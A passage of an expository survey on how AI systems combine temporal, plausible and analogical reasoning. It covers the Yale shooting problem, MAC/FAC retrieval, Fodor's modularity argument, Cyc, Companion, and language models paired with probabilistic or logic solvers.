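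Hanks and McDermott found the fault because the story was so small that everybody knew the right answer. They pointed out that in a large theory it can be very hard to work out what the circumscription axioms imply. The error is also easy to miss because the program asserts nothing absurd and only fails to draw a conclusion. Suppose a carton of milk has spoiled, the cook waits a minute, and a guest then drinks from it. A theory built like the Yale one implies only that either the guest falls ill or the milk recovered during the wait, so the program doesn't predict that the guest will fall ill.

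## Joining analogy with the other two: finding the relevant case and weighing it

The Yale story contained every fact needed to answer its question, but an analogy also needs a fact from somewhere else. The cook has to think of the cream before she can learn anything from it, and nothing in the kitchen points to it. She must then decide how much weight to give that one afternoon last summer, compared with the general rule about milk and the label on this carton.

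### Why useful cases stay forgotten

People often fail to think of a case that would help them. In experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in the early 1980s, participants read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. They were then asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming healthy tissue. The matching answer is to aim weak rays at the tumour from several directions. *MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) reports that about 30% of participants solved the problem unaided, but 80% to 90% did so when told to think about the story. Most participants therefore remembered the story well enough to use it, but often didn't think of it without being prompted.

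In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) studied which similarities bring a case to mind. In one of their stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk called Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. Karla offers him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. In an analogous story, one country fires badly aimed missiles at another and then accepts its computers. Participants read 32 stories. About a week later, they read 20 new ones and wrote down any old story that each reminded them of.

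| What the two stories share | People reminded of the old story | MAC/FAC program |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and causal structure | 56% | 78% |
| Characters, but not causal structure | 53% | 44% |
| Causal structure, but not characters | 12% | 22% |
| Only individual events | 9% | 0% |

The participants also rated how well conclusions from one story would carry over to the other. They gave low ratings to the matches based on characters alone, though they had recalled those matches easily.

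### A cheap filter and a careful match

The last column of the table comes from MAC/FAC, a program that Forbus and colleagues built to reproduce this pattern. It looks for a past case in two stages because aligning two descriptions properly is slow. On their workstation, the Structure-Mapping Engine took about four seconds per pair, whereas a crude comparison took 0.002 seconds. At those speeds, going through a million remembered cases would take 46 days with the engine and 33 minutes with the crude comparison.

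The program works like this:

1. Count how often each relation and attribute occurs in a description, ignoring what it applies to. This list of counts is the *content vector*.
2. Multiply each count for the new situation by the matching count for a remembered case, and add the products. Divide by the lengths of the two vectors, so that a long description does not win merely by being long.
3. Keep the case with the highest score and any others within 10% of it.
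4. Run the Structure-Mapping Engine on those few cases, and again keep the best and any within 10% of it.

Suppose the record of today's kitchen contains "stood-warm(milk, ten hours)", "in(milk, carton)" and "white(milk)", and the cook has three memories.

| Memory | What its record contains | Filter score | Structural score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paint in a tin | in, white | 2 / (√3 × √2) = 0.82 | 2.04 |
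| Last summer's cream | stood-warm, in, white, cause, curdled | 3 / (√3 × √5) = 0.77 | 3.08 |
| A camping trip on which some meat went off | stood-warm and 29 other relations, none of them in today's record | 1 / (√3 × √30) = 0.11 | Not calculated |

The filter gives the paint the highest score, since everything in the paint's record also appears in today's. It also keeps the cream, whose score is within 10% of the paint's. The structural scores are then calculated with the same simplified rules as in the earlier milk example, except that they also count attributes. The cream scores well above the paint, and the program infers that the milk has curdled. The camping trip could have supported a similar conclusion, but the filter discards it before the Structure-Mapping Engine can compare it with the milk.

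The cook used subtraction, and the assumption that the carton stayed put, to infer that the milk stood warm for ten hours. Without that result, today's record contains only "in" and "white". The paint then scores a perfect 1.0 and the cream only 0.63, so the filter discards the cream. In this example, the temporal conclusion has to come before the search of memory, or the analogy never arises.

MAC/FAC reproduced the order of people's remindings, as intended. Its percentages are not directly comparable with people's, because the program searched for variants of the original stories while people searched for the originals. When Forbus and colleagues set the filter to keep only cases within 1% of the best score, no analogies got through. At 30% or more, the program usually retrieved too many analogies, and at looser settings it also retrieved irrelevant stories. Vectors that counted only attributes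 never reproduced the human pattern, and vectors that counted only relations did so only when the filter passed about half of the memory to the slow stage.

A program that retrieves cases the way people do will usually miss those that look different from the present one. Trying harder does not seem to help people much. In another experiment that Forbus and colleagues describe, participants read proverbs and later had to recall any that a new proverb brought to mind. One group was told to report as many as possible, but only those with a similar underlying meaning. This group reported far fewer superficial matches than the other group, but no more analogies.

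Many case-based reasoning programs avoid this by filing each case under an abstract theme, such as "an enemy won over by a gift". The hawk and the missiles would then be filed together. But someone has to choose the themes and file every case, and a case filed under one theme is hard to find when another theme matters. MAC/FAC needs no such index, but it does need cases to be described in consistent wording. In 1994 its vocabulary had only a few hundred terms, and Forbus and colleagues thought a realistic one might need hundreds of thousands.

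### Fodor's argument that anything may be relevant

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the difficulty was much more fundamental than slow matching. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perceptual systems are modular but that the central systems, which form beliefs, are not. A module in his sense is *encapsulated*, meaning that while it works it can use only its input and its own store of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the standard example, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system cannot use the measurement.

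Fodor argued that forming a belief is different because anything a person knows may turn out to bear on it. In science, he wrote, "our botany constrains our astronomy" if anyone can find the connection. The cook's opinion of the milk could likewise depend on a neighbour's remark that the heating was off all day. A belief's plausibility also depends on how simple and coherent it makes the whole body of beliefs, which can't be judged from any one belief alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) gives the argument's conclusion that the systems that form beliefs are not modules, because an encapsulated system cannot take all of this into account.

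Analogy is the clearest case, because its value lies in connecting subjects that seemed unrelated. Someone who stores knowledge about hawks separately from knowledge about missiles won't notice the likeness between the two stories. Fodor remarked in 1983 that although everybody thought analogy important, "nobody knows anything about how it works". He was pessimistic about a science of such processes, because science succeeds by isolating parts that behave roughly the same alone as they do together.

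However, Fodor's conclusion rules out only sealed parts, and the modules he had in mind mostly divide the mind by subject, such as faces or speech. An engineer could still build separate components for temporal, plausible and analogical reasoning if all of them could consult the same memory. The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a similarly loose notion of a module, which may use some outside information but not all of it. According to the encyclopedia, this changes what "module" means and does not refute Fodor's original point.

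Richard Samuels distinguishes between having access to information and reading it. A system can be free to consult anything in memory without going through all of it each time. MAC/FAC partly illustrates this, since it checks a summary of every case but aligns only a few. The distinction answers the worry that an unsealed system must be too slow. It does not show that the system will consult the right information, since the camping trip was accessible too.

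The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that people are as good at this as Fodor assumes. In *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), he points out that science depends on thousands of people working over centuries and checking one another's results, while an everyday inference takes one brain a few seconds. Fodor had anticipated the suggestion that people rely on rough shortcuts, and replied that choosing the right shortcut can itself depend on anything one knows. For example, someone deciding whether to follow Jones's advice to buy potato futures has to judge Jones as well as the potato market. Pinker answers that people often choose badly, as investors did in the dot-com bubble.

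Pinker also describes networks in which one fact activates others that share its content, with no central search. Thinking of liquid mercury can bring to mind liquid water and the fact that water is liquid only at some temperatures. A person may then conclude that whether mercury is liquid also depends on temperature, and so that metals need not be solid or liquid by nature. Shanahan and Baars, in *Applying Global Workspace Theory to the Frame Problem*, likewise propose that many processes work in parallel while a single sequence of thought draws on their results, so nothing has to check each item in turn for relevance.

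The reminding experiments support Pinker on the main point. People who recall only 12% of the analogous stories can't reliably find whatever is relevant, so a machine could match them without that ability. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* still argues that everyday thinking resembles scientific inference, though not in exactly the way Fodor claimed. Fodor's challenge also remains fair for the occasional successes, in which a person connects two subjects that no designer would have thought to link.

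### How much a past case should count

Suppose the cook does remember the cream. A rule about milk, a single memory and a printed label now all bear on one question, and she needs a common scale to compare them. The cognitive scientist Allan Collins and the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski proposed one. *Toward a Formal Theory of Human Plausible Reasoning* (1981) outlined how a small set of elements could generate many types of plausible inference, and they published the core theory as *The Logic of Plausible Reasoning* in 1989.

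The theory starts from a statement such as "daffodils and roses grow in England" and allows four moves from England to somewhere else.

| Move | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Generalisation | Daffodils and roses grow in Europe |
| Specialisation | Daffodils and roses grow in Surrey |
| Similarity | Daffodils and roses grow in Holland |
| Dissimilarity | Daffodils and roses do not grow in Brazil |

The same four moves apply to the flowers, so a person might infer, for example, that peonies grow in England because they are like roses. The system therefore includes both analogy, as a similarity move, and the application of a default, as a specialisation move.

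Each move has numerical certainty parameters, including how certain the starting statement is, how frequently it holds, how typical a member is of its group, and how similar two things are. Similarity always means similarity in some respect, and a further parameter measures how strongly that respect determines the property in question. This matters because two cases can be alike in most ways and still call for opposite conclusions. Blass and Forbus give the example of someone throwing a ball of paper, an egg or a small white stone at another person's head. All three are the same size, but only the stone is likely to cause serious injury.

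Collins and Michalski left open exactly how to combine the parameters. Simple multiplication is enough to show the idea, with invented numbers. The cook's inference from the cream is a similarity move:

- The cream spoiled after standing in the warm (certainty 0.95).
- The milk is like the cream in the respects that affect spoiling (similarity 0.8).
- Those respects largely determine whether a dairy product spoils (dependency 0.9).
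- Therefore the milk has spoiled: 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.68.

Her inference from the general rule is a specialisation move:

- Milk that stands out all day spoils (frequency 0.9).
- This carton is typical of such milk (typicality 0.95).
- Therefore the milk has spoiled: 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86.

The default rule gives stronger support than the analogy. Then she reads "long-life" on the unopened carton. The similarity to the cream drops to perhaps 0.1 and the typicality to 0.05, which reduces the support from the analogy to about 0.09 and from the default rule to about 0.05. A specialisation from her knowledge of long-life milk supports the opposite conclusion at about 0.99. One observation has weakened both the analogy and the default, without a separate rule about which takes priority.

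This works only if the cook knows that sealing and heat treatment affect spoiling. If she thinks that only warmth and dairy content matter, the similarity stays at 0.8 despite the label. The weight of an analogy therefore depends on the same causal and default knowledge that the analogy competes with.

Combining the two moves is also tricky when they agree. If the cook treats them as independent evidence, she gets 1 − (1 − 0.68)(1 − 0.86), or about 96%. But if her belief that milk spoils came partly from the afternoon with the cream, she has counted that afternoon twice.

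An analogy is most useful when direct experience is scarce. Suppose the cook counts the cream as 0.8 of a spoiled carton of milk. If she has no experience of milk and starts from even odds, as if she had seen one spoiled carton and one good one, the cream raises her estimate of the chance of spoilage from 50% to 1.8 / 2.8, or 64%. If she already has records of 900 spoiled cartons and 100 good ones, it raises the estimate only from 90% to 90.01%. However, when direct experience is scarce, a reasoner also has the least basis for judging the similarity.

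### One analogy after another

A single remembered case rarely explains a whole situation. Blass and Forbus therefore had their program search repeatedly, a method they call *analogical chaining*. MAC/FAC retrieves a small case, and the Structure-Mapping Engine applies that case's conclusions to the situation. The program then searches again using the original facts and the new conclusions, so each inference can lead it to more cases. It sets aside any case that adds nothing and reconsiders it once there is something new to match. It stops when its description of the situation covers one of the candidate answers or when no inferences remain.

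The method can explain an event when the situation matches the effect in a stored causal relation, or predict one when it matches the cause. The ambulance question shows why the order of retrievals matters. "Falling out of bed hurts" has nothing to do with telephones or ambulances, so a single search might well have missed it, but it became easier to find once the program had inferred that the mother's son was hurt.

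The seven test questions came from the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), which asks the solver to pick the more likely of two possible causes or results. One asks whether an egg splattered because someone dropped it or because someone boiled it. Each question took two or three analogies, and five of the six that the program got right on the first attempt used the same small case, that a violent impact causes harm. This reuse is encouraging, although six of the seven questions were about violent impacts.

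At the time, three systems that relied on statistics from text had attempted the entire test and scored between 63% and 70%. Blass and Forbus took this as a sign that text-based methods had an upper limit, but Google's T5, a language model also trained on text, scored about 95% on COPA in 2019. Analogical chaining can't be compared with these figures because it was tested on seven chosen questions.

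The experiment also left out much of what the other kinds of reasoning would contribute. The program deleted the part of each question that asked for a cause or a result, because in most COPA questions only one answer is plausible either way, so it never had to check that a cause came before its effect. "My ears were ringing" would lead it to the concert whether the question asked what happened before or after.

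The program's conclusions also had no weights, so it could not mark its odd guess about a loud concert as less likely than a fall. As in default logic, a conclusion at the end of a long chain of inferences had the same standing as one drawn directly. A bad guess could also affect the next search, because it became part of the description that the program matched against memory.

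## Systems built to use several kinds of reasoning

At each step, analogical chaining looks for another case. A system that can also apply rules and work out dates has to choose among these methods at every step, and it needs a way to respond when their results conflict. Builders have left these decisions to competing programs, a supervisor, a language model that writes a formal program, or what a neural network learns in training.

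### Cyc

Doug Lenat started Cyc, named after "encyclopedia", in 1984. According to Davis and Marcus, the team originally planned to spend ten years writing down the content of 400 sample encyclopedia articles, together with everything a reader must already know to understand them. The team seems to have dropped the articles early on but kept its interest in what readers already know. The facts it entered include that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table (Lenat 1995).

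To find commonsense facts, Cyc's staff read ordinary sentences and looked for what the writer had taken for granted. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of someone leading a horse into a barn while "its head" is still wet. Readers take "its" to mean the horse's, but would take it to mean the barn's if the sentence said "its roof", because they know that horses have heads and barns have roofs. Before entering a fact, the staff made it as general as they could while keeping it true by default, in this case that animals have heads.

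Generalising saved a great deal of work. Lenat and Marcus estimate that it would take about a hundred million separate rules to keep the 10,000 most common kinds of living things distinct from one another, with one rule stating that no moose is a mouse, for example. Cyc instead uses the biologists' classification and a single default rule that two groups share no members unless one contains the other. The team still spent four decades and 2,000 person-years writing tens of millions of statements. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the total at about 30 million and the cost at $200 million.

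The staff write each statement in CycL, a logical language that can express nearly anything people say to one another, including what one person wants another to believe. Reasoning directly in such a language is extremely slow, so Cyc also stores many facts in special formats and uses inference modules that each work quickly on one type of problem. It had 20 modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 thirty years later. One module handles questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way. It looks up the answer in a stored list of which places contain which others, so it doesn't have to follow dozens of links from city to state to country and onwards. Other modules solve simultaneous equations or balance chemical equations.

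When someone asks Cyc a question, every module in effect gets a chance to work on it. The module that can make progress with the least computation takes a step, and then all the modules work on the problem again with the new result included. This continues until Cyc finds an answer or reaches its time limit. A module that uses more computation than it estimated loses its turn.

Cyc's designers kept a general theorem prover, which could in principle work on any problem, as a last resort. Lenat reports that more than a million consecutive queries that reached it ran out of time. The team switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster. This is good evidence that specialised components are more practical than a general prover, at least when the knowledge is in a very expressive logic. But most of Cyc's modules handle a type of problem, such as quadratic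 equations, rather than a kind of reasoning, such as temporal, plausible or analogical reasoning.

Lenat and Marcus illustrate the reasoning with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. To decide whether the person is smiling, Cyc assumes that they are not and looks for a contradiction. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so this person loves the daughter. A first step is an important achievement, and someone who sees an event knows who did what. People are happy to learn that someone they love has achieved something important, and happy people smile. This contradicts the assumption, so Cyc concludes that the person is smiling. Because each rule is only usually true, Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument rather than a proof.

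Cyc often finds arguments on both sides of a question and applies further rules to choose between them. Suppose Fred is Spanish and lives in the city of Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but in Lenat and Marcus's example most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc gives priority to the argument from the narrower group, which is the specificity principle from default logic, and concludes that Fred speaks Basque.

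Cyc also avoids many conflicts by assigning each statement to a *context*. "There are Jedi" is true in the context of Star Wars and false in that of the real world. Contexts can also represent periods, so a statement about the king of Sweden can belong to one span of years, and statements in the 2023 context do not have to mention the year.

Lenat and Marcus list sixteen abilities that a trustworthy AI needs. One is estimating how likely a fact is to hold at other times. If you own a house today, you probably owned it two years ago, but the probability falls as the gap grows, and drops suddenly at events such as a divorce. Dean and Kanazawa's survivor functions express the same idea. The list also includes analogy between distant subjects, but none of the paper's examples of Cyc's reasoning is an analogy. The paper is therefore weak evidence that Cyc combines analogy with temporal and plausible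 reasoning.

### How outsiders have judged Cyc

Davis and Marcus wrote in 2015 that outsiders could hardly tell what Cyc had achieved. Several organisations had evaluated it, but none had published the results. Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, had published few examples of its commonsense reasoning, and it was unclear how much of Cyc's knowledge concerned everyday life rather than specialised subjects such as medical records and terrorism. The free version released in 2012 contained 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, most of which only placed things in categories. A version for researchers had 500,000 concepts and five million facts.

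People who tried to use Cyc often struggled. Davis and Marcus quote a 2010 report by Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran on the version for researchers, which had more than 20,000 contexts, nested up to 50 levels deep. Some contexts were almost empty, and redundant links made the structure hard to follow. Wolfram writes in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that he admired the project but never managed to use Cyc.

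According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a company called Lucid was selling Cyc commercially. Lucid worked with the Cleveland Clinic on a system that would let doctors type requests for patients who had a particular infection after a particular heart operation, and would explain why each patient matched. Such a system needs a great deal of medical knowledge, so its success would be weak evidence of common sense.

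Liu concludes that Cyc failed. Lenat had predicted that once people had entered enough knowledge, Cyc would learn by reading and eventually run its own experiments, and this never happened. Liu's conclusion is fair as a judgment of Lenat's main goal, but it doesn't establish how well Cyc answers everyday questions from the knowledge it has, which a published test could have measured.

Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models. Cyc could check a model's claims, or generate millions of obvious statements for it to train on, such as that people believe cats can breathe. A language model could translate English into CycL. The Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The resulting formula looked impressive but represented the date as the thing that touched the object. The team thought even a garbled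 translation might be a useful starting point for Cyc.

The paper's best support comes from an earlier project that paired Cyc with statistics. A database showed correlations between mutations and diseases, many of them accidental. For each correlation, Cyc looked for a causal chain that could explain it, such as one leading from a mutation to a protein and eventually to osteoporosis. These chains implied further facts that researchers could check in the patients' records, such as a slightly raised vitamin D level. Lenat and Marcus give no figures for how often the predictions held.

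### Cognitive architectures

A *cognitive architecture* is a general design for an intelligent program. It specifies what the program remembers, how it reasons and how it decides what to do next. Kenneth Forbus's group at Northwestern University built one called Companion, which reasons mainly by analogy. Much of its general knowledge comes from the released parts of Cyc.

Companion also uses *qualitative reasoning*, which concerns whether quantities rise or fall, not their exact values. For example, if the temperature of a gas in a closed container rises, so does its pressure. Davis and Marcus count qualitative reasoning among the field's few real successes. Forbus's version covers physical processes such as flowing and heating, and gives Companion a limited account of change over time. Davis and Marcus note that the method cannot explain why an American football rolls smoothly on its side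 but not end over end, because that depends on the ball's three-dimensional shape.

Companion divides its work among several programs that run at the same time. While one works on the problem, another uses MAC/FAC to search memory for similar cases. The Structure-Mapping Engine then carries conclusions from the retrieved case over to the problem. The first program can combine these conclusions with general rules and qualitative reasoning.

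Companion can also merge similar cases into a general description. Suppose it has stored four cases of dairy products left in a warm kitchen, and the product curdled in three of them. It aligns the four cases and records how often each fact appears. "Stood in a warm kitchen" appears in 100% of them, "curdled" in 75%, and "in a jug" in perhaps 25%. The next time someone leaves milk out, Companion can match the situation with this description instead of with a single case. The description works much like a default rule with a frequency attached, and nobody had to write it. Analogy therefore produces the general knowledge that plausible inference uses.

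Matthew Klenk and Forbus tested Companion on physics problems like those in the Advanced Placement exams for American school students. It started with basic mathematics and everyday knowledge but no physics equations, and learned from worked solutions which equations and assumptions to use. The Educational Testing Service, which runs large American exams, administered the experiment. The worked solutions helped Companion solve several types of new problem, including some that combined ideas from earlier ones. But Companion received the problems as formal statements, so the experiment did not test whether it could read them in ordinary language. Everyday reasoning has been tested less. Blass and Forbus, for example, used seven questions.

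In 2004, after a meeting on the island of St Thomas, Marvin Minsky, Push Singh and Aaron Sloman proposed that a machine should have many ways of representing knowledge and many ways of reasoning, along with information about what each is good for. They thought no single method would turn out to be the best and that researchers should stop looking for one. One of Minsky's charts sorts methods by how many causes a problem has and how large their effects are. It matches logic to problems with a few causes that have large effects, neural networks to problems with many causes that have small effects, and analogy to problems in between.

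The supervisor in this design consists of *critics*, small programs that each detect a type of difficulty and switch on a suitable way of thinking. A critic might detect that a plan has failed twice and start a search for a similar past failure. The critics are arranged in layers, with lower layers responding to the world and higher ones to the machine's own thinking, for example when it has spent too long on one approach.

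Singh built a version called EM-ONE for his doctoral thesis in 2005. It controlled two simulated characters who tried to build a table together, and drew on a small library of stories about physical, social and mental events. EM-ONE showed that critics can switch between ways of thinking in such a scene. Its scope was very limited, and Singh wrote the stories with these problems in mind.

This design comes closest to what Brachman and Levesque later asked for, a control system that notices trouble and decides what knowledge to use. But its critics now have to determine what is relevant. A robot waiter will stop pouring when it sees the cockroach only if one of its critics treats a dead insect as a sign of trouble, and somebody has to write that critic or find a way for the machine to learn it.

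### A language model that writes a program

Language models can handle almost any subject but may combine evidence inconsistently. Researchers have therefore paired them with solvers, which combine evidence exactly but need the problem written in formal symbols. The language model translates the problem into symbols, and the solver does the reasoning.

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, apply this to Fodor's problem that anything a person knows may be relevant. They suggest that people build a small mental model for each situation and reason carefully only within it. In symbols, if A is the answer, τ (tau) the problem and K everything the reasoner knows, then

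P(A | τ, K) ≈ P(A | M)

where M is a small model containing only the knowledge that matters for this problem.

In their system, a language model writes M as a *probabilistic program*, a program that makes random choices, so that each run simulates one way events could have gone. The following question is invented but resembles those in the study. Kai and Lee race canoes against each other. Kai wins the first three races. In race 4 he rolls his ankle and they abandon the race. Kai then loses race 5. Who will win race 6?

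1. The language model translates the results and the question into formal expressions, such as "Kai beat Lee in race 1". At this stage, "beat" has no definition.
2. It writes down, in English, background knowledge that seems relevant: some people are stronger rowers than others, the stronger rower usually wins, and a rolled ankle slows a rower from then on.
3. It lists which of these things depend on which. The result of a race depends on the rowers' strength and on any injury.
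4. It turns the description into a program with numbers. Suppose Kai and Lee are equally likely to be the stronger, and the stronger wins 80% of the time. With a bad ankle, Kai wins 30% of the time if he is the stronger and 10% if he is not.
5. An inference engine runs the program many times, discards the runs that do not match the known results, and counts the rest.

In the first few stages, the system produces several candidates, and the language model scores them and keeps the best. In the fourth, it keeps the first program that runs.

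Kai is the stronger rower in 50,000 of 100,000 simulated tournaments. He wins races 1 to 3 and loses race 5 in about 17,920 of those (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 35.84%). When Lee is the stronger rower, the same results occur in only about 360 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.72%). Kai is the stronger rower in 98% of the 18,280 matching runs, but he has only a 30% chance of winning race 6 because his ankle is bad.

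This example uses all three kinds of reasoning. The default that an injury lasts is temporal and links race 4 to race 6, and the probabilities represent plausible inference. The role of analogy is less direct. Wong and colleagues gave the language model example programs for other sports, so it could base the structure of a canoe-racing program on one for tug-of-war.

### Where the program goes wrong

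The system had the most trouble with the temporal part of this example. When people added comments such as one saying that a rower was fast until an injury in match 4, the language model often wrote programs that did not carry the injury forward. If the program applies Kai's injury to race 4 alone, the same calculation gives him a 76% chance of winning race 6. The inference engine cannot detect this mistake, because the arithmetic is correct. The programs improved after Wong and colleagues supplied an example with an ordering of events and a library of functions for "before" and "after", but the system had not worked out these concepts by itself.

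Wong and colleagues compared the system's answers with people's in three experiments. In the first, 78 people read detailed descriptions of tug-of-war, canoe and biathlon tournaments and judged the athletes' strength, their effort or accuracy in particular matches, and who would win the next match. In the second, 80 people read briefer descriptions and had to fill in the background themselves. In the third, 20 people judged stories to which other participants had added unexpected details, such as an energy drink or a pulled muscle.

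The system's answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants' answers matched the other half's. The same language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, matched people less well when it answered without a program, even when it reasoned in words first. The gap was largest in the third experiment, which contained the most surprises. On the biathlon, the two approaches did about equally well, perhaps because most participants did not know the sport.

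Wong and colleagues also noticed that the language model alone often changed its estimates too much after a single surprising result. After one loss by a fast athlete, it could rate a slower rival as equally fast. The canoe program, by contrast, would still give Kai a 94% chance of being the stronger after his loss in race 5, even without an injury to explain it.

These results strongly support the idea that people reason in small coherent models. They are weaker evidence about what AI needs, because the study measured agreement with people rather than correctness and used a language model far less capable than those of 2026. Wong and colleagues expect newer reasoning models both to do better at the task on their own and to write better programs, so it is unclear how much advantage the combination still has.

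The method also takes a lot of computation. In the canoe example, the engine discards 82% of the runs, and each additional fact about the tournament leaves fewer runs that match. Wong and colleagues had to use half as many matching samples in the third experiment as in the others. The programs also sometimes left out details from the language model's English descriptions. In one case, the model wrote that a team's speed was the average of its rowers' speeds, but the program didn't take an average.

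### Logic programs for time and defaults

A solver for logic can replace the probabilistic engine. Many researchers use *answer set programming*, a style of logic programming that Delgrande and colleagues describe as, in its basic form, a fragment of Reiter's default logic. Kai's ankle needs only two lines:

injured(kai, 4).

injured(P, T+1) :- injured(P, T), not recovered(P, T+1).

The symbol ":-" means "if", and "not" means that the program cannot show something. The second line states that an injured person is still injured at the next race unless there is evidence of recovery. The solver concludes that Kai is injured in races 5 and 6. If a user adds that he had recovered by race 6, the solver withdraws its conclusion about that race. The program combines persistence with defaults and avoids the Yale problem, because the solver does not accept an unsupported recovery.

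Zhun Yang, Adam Ishay and Joohyung Lee tried this combination in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning from Text* (2023). GPT-3 translated sentences into facts, and an answer set solver combined them with a small set of hand-written rules. The researchers could reuse rules about actions and change for different tasks, and needed only a few examples to show GPT-3 how to translate. The system matched or beat the best earlier systems on several tests, including simple stories in which people walk between rooms and carry things. But such stories use a small vocabulary and state events plainly, so they are much easier to translate than newspaper articles. The solver also cannot detect mistranslated sentences.

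*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) proposes s(CASP), a related logic programming system, as an alternative to Cyc. s(CASP) is goal-directed, meaning it starts with the question and looks for rules that could answer it. The paper adopts Lenat and Marcus's list of sixteen abilities and adds two more, but criticizes Cyc as proprietary and complex. It aims to cover the list with a few general mechanisms instead of the more than one thousand modules in Cyc. Such a system would be much easier to maintain, though someone would still have to supply the rules.

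If two defaults in a logic program contradict each other and neither has an exception written in, the solver may return two sets of beliefs, as default logic does for Nixon, and leave the choice to the user. A probabilistic program instead always gives one set of probabilities. In Wong and colleagues' system, these depend on numbers that the language model generated.

### Training a model to combine them

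Developers of the leading language models mostly rely on training to combine the kinds of reasoning. They give a model problems with answers that a program can check, let it write out long attempts, and adjust the network so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. If checking the order of events or comparing the problem to a similar case tends to lead to right answers, the model does it more often.

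Some researchers have tried training the abilities separately. *Beyond 'Aha!'* (2025) describes a method with three stages. The first produces three specialist copies of one model, each trained on automatically generated puzzles of a different type:

- The deduction specialist gets a set of logical rules and a proposed assignment of true and false, and must check whether every rule holds.
- The induction specialist sees a sequence with missing terms, such as 3, 6, ?, 12, and must find the pattern and fill the gap.
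- The abduction specialist gets a goal and a tangle of rules in which working forwards from the facts is deliberately difficult. It has to guess what would lead to the goal and check those guesses against the facts.

The second stage merges the specialists by combining the numbers inside the three networks. If θ stands for all the numbers in a network, the merged model is a weighted sum:

θ(merged) = a × θ(deduction) + b × θ(induction) + c × θ(abduction)

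The weights a, b and c control how much each specialist contributes. In the third stage, the merged model trains on ordinary problems in fields such as mathematics and programming. On tests of mathematics, coding and science, the method raised performance by more than 10% over the starting models.

The merged system is a single network with no separate abduction component, so the specialists are better evidence for training each ability separately than for building separate components. None of the three specialists learns about time, and their puzzles are far from everyday reasoning. Each puzzle has an answer that a program can check, whereas the person who finds an empty mailbox can only judge which explanation is most likely.

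*Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026) tested how far such training carries over, using worked examples of deduction, induction and abduction written by stronger models. Deduction, the traditional favourite, generally brought the largest gains on problems outside the training domain. This somewhat weakens the case for Davis and Marcus's recommendation to give more attention to analogy and reasoning to the best explanation, but the training material was symbolic puzzles, which suit deduction.

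*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) added analogy to deduction, induction and abduction, and varied the number of steps the training puzzles needed (their depth) and the complexity of their settings. On combinations of depth and complexity left out of training, models kept about 50% to 70% of their gains in deduction, induction and analogy. In abduction, they did worse on these combinations than before training, and the drop was statistically significant for six of the ten training mixtures.

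The paper reports that deduction, induction and abduction developed well, while analogy showed "mode collapse", in which training narrows a model to a few ways of answering. The most strongly linked abilities were deduction and abduction, and induction and analogy. It is uncertain whether this also holds for everyday problems. If it does, training a model in one kind of reasoning will do little for some of the others, and developers will have to include each kind in the training.

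This design and the previous one are becoming less distinct, because a model that reasons at length can also write and run its own programs, as GPT-4 did when it used code to count positions in scrambled alphabets. Such a model also learns during training when to call a solver.

### Who chooses, and what settles a conflict

| Design | What chooses the kind of reasoning | What settles a conflict |
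|---|---|---|
| Cyc | A contest won by the cheapest module that can make progress | Rules for ranking arguments, such as specific above general |
| Companion | Its designers, who made analogy the main method | How well each case matches, then any checks against rules |
| Minsky, Singh and Sloman | Critics that recognise types of difficulty | Critics in a higher layer |
| Language model with a solver | The language model, as it writes the program | Bayes' rule, or exceptions written into the logic |
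| Language model trained to reason at length | Habits formed in training | The same habits, with no separate step |

Cyc chooses between reasoning modules by how much computing time they need. This is sensible when the modules would reach the same answer, but it doesn't help when different kinds of reasoning would reach different answers. The cook can subtract 8:00 from 18:00 much faster than she can remember last summer's cream, so if her time runs out after the subtraction, she never considers the cream. Cyc's rules for ranking arguments can't correct for this, because they apply only to arguments it has already found.

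The critics are a better answer in principle because they choose a method by the type of difficulty, but the main evidence that they work is Singh's small demonstration. The language model that writes a program also chooses by what the situation seems to need, and Wong and colleagues tested this on stories with details they had not planned. The model chooses once, before the solver starts. If the solver's answer is absurd, their system does not send the problem back for a new program, although people often respond to an absurd conclusion by reconsidering their assumptions.

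A language model that reasons at length can go back in this way, for example by starting again when it works out halfway through that the milk is long-life. However, its developers cannot easily find out why one consideration outweighed another. With Cyc, a user can read the arguments on both sides, and with a probabilistic program, they can change the effect of Kai's ankle and run it again. A language model's written reasoning may weigh a default against an exception, but training that rewards only the final answer does not ensure that the written reasons produced that answer.

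## How well language models combine kinds of reasoning

Researchers test how a language model weighs two considerations by writing questions in which one should override the other. The best-known question of this kind spread on social media in February 2026. In it, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed.

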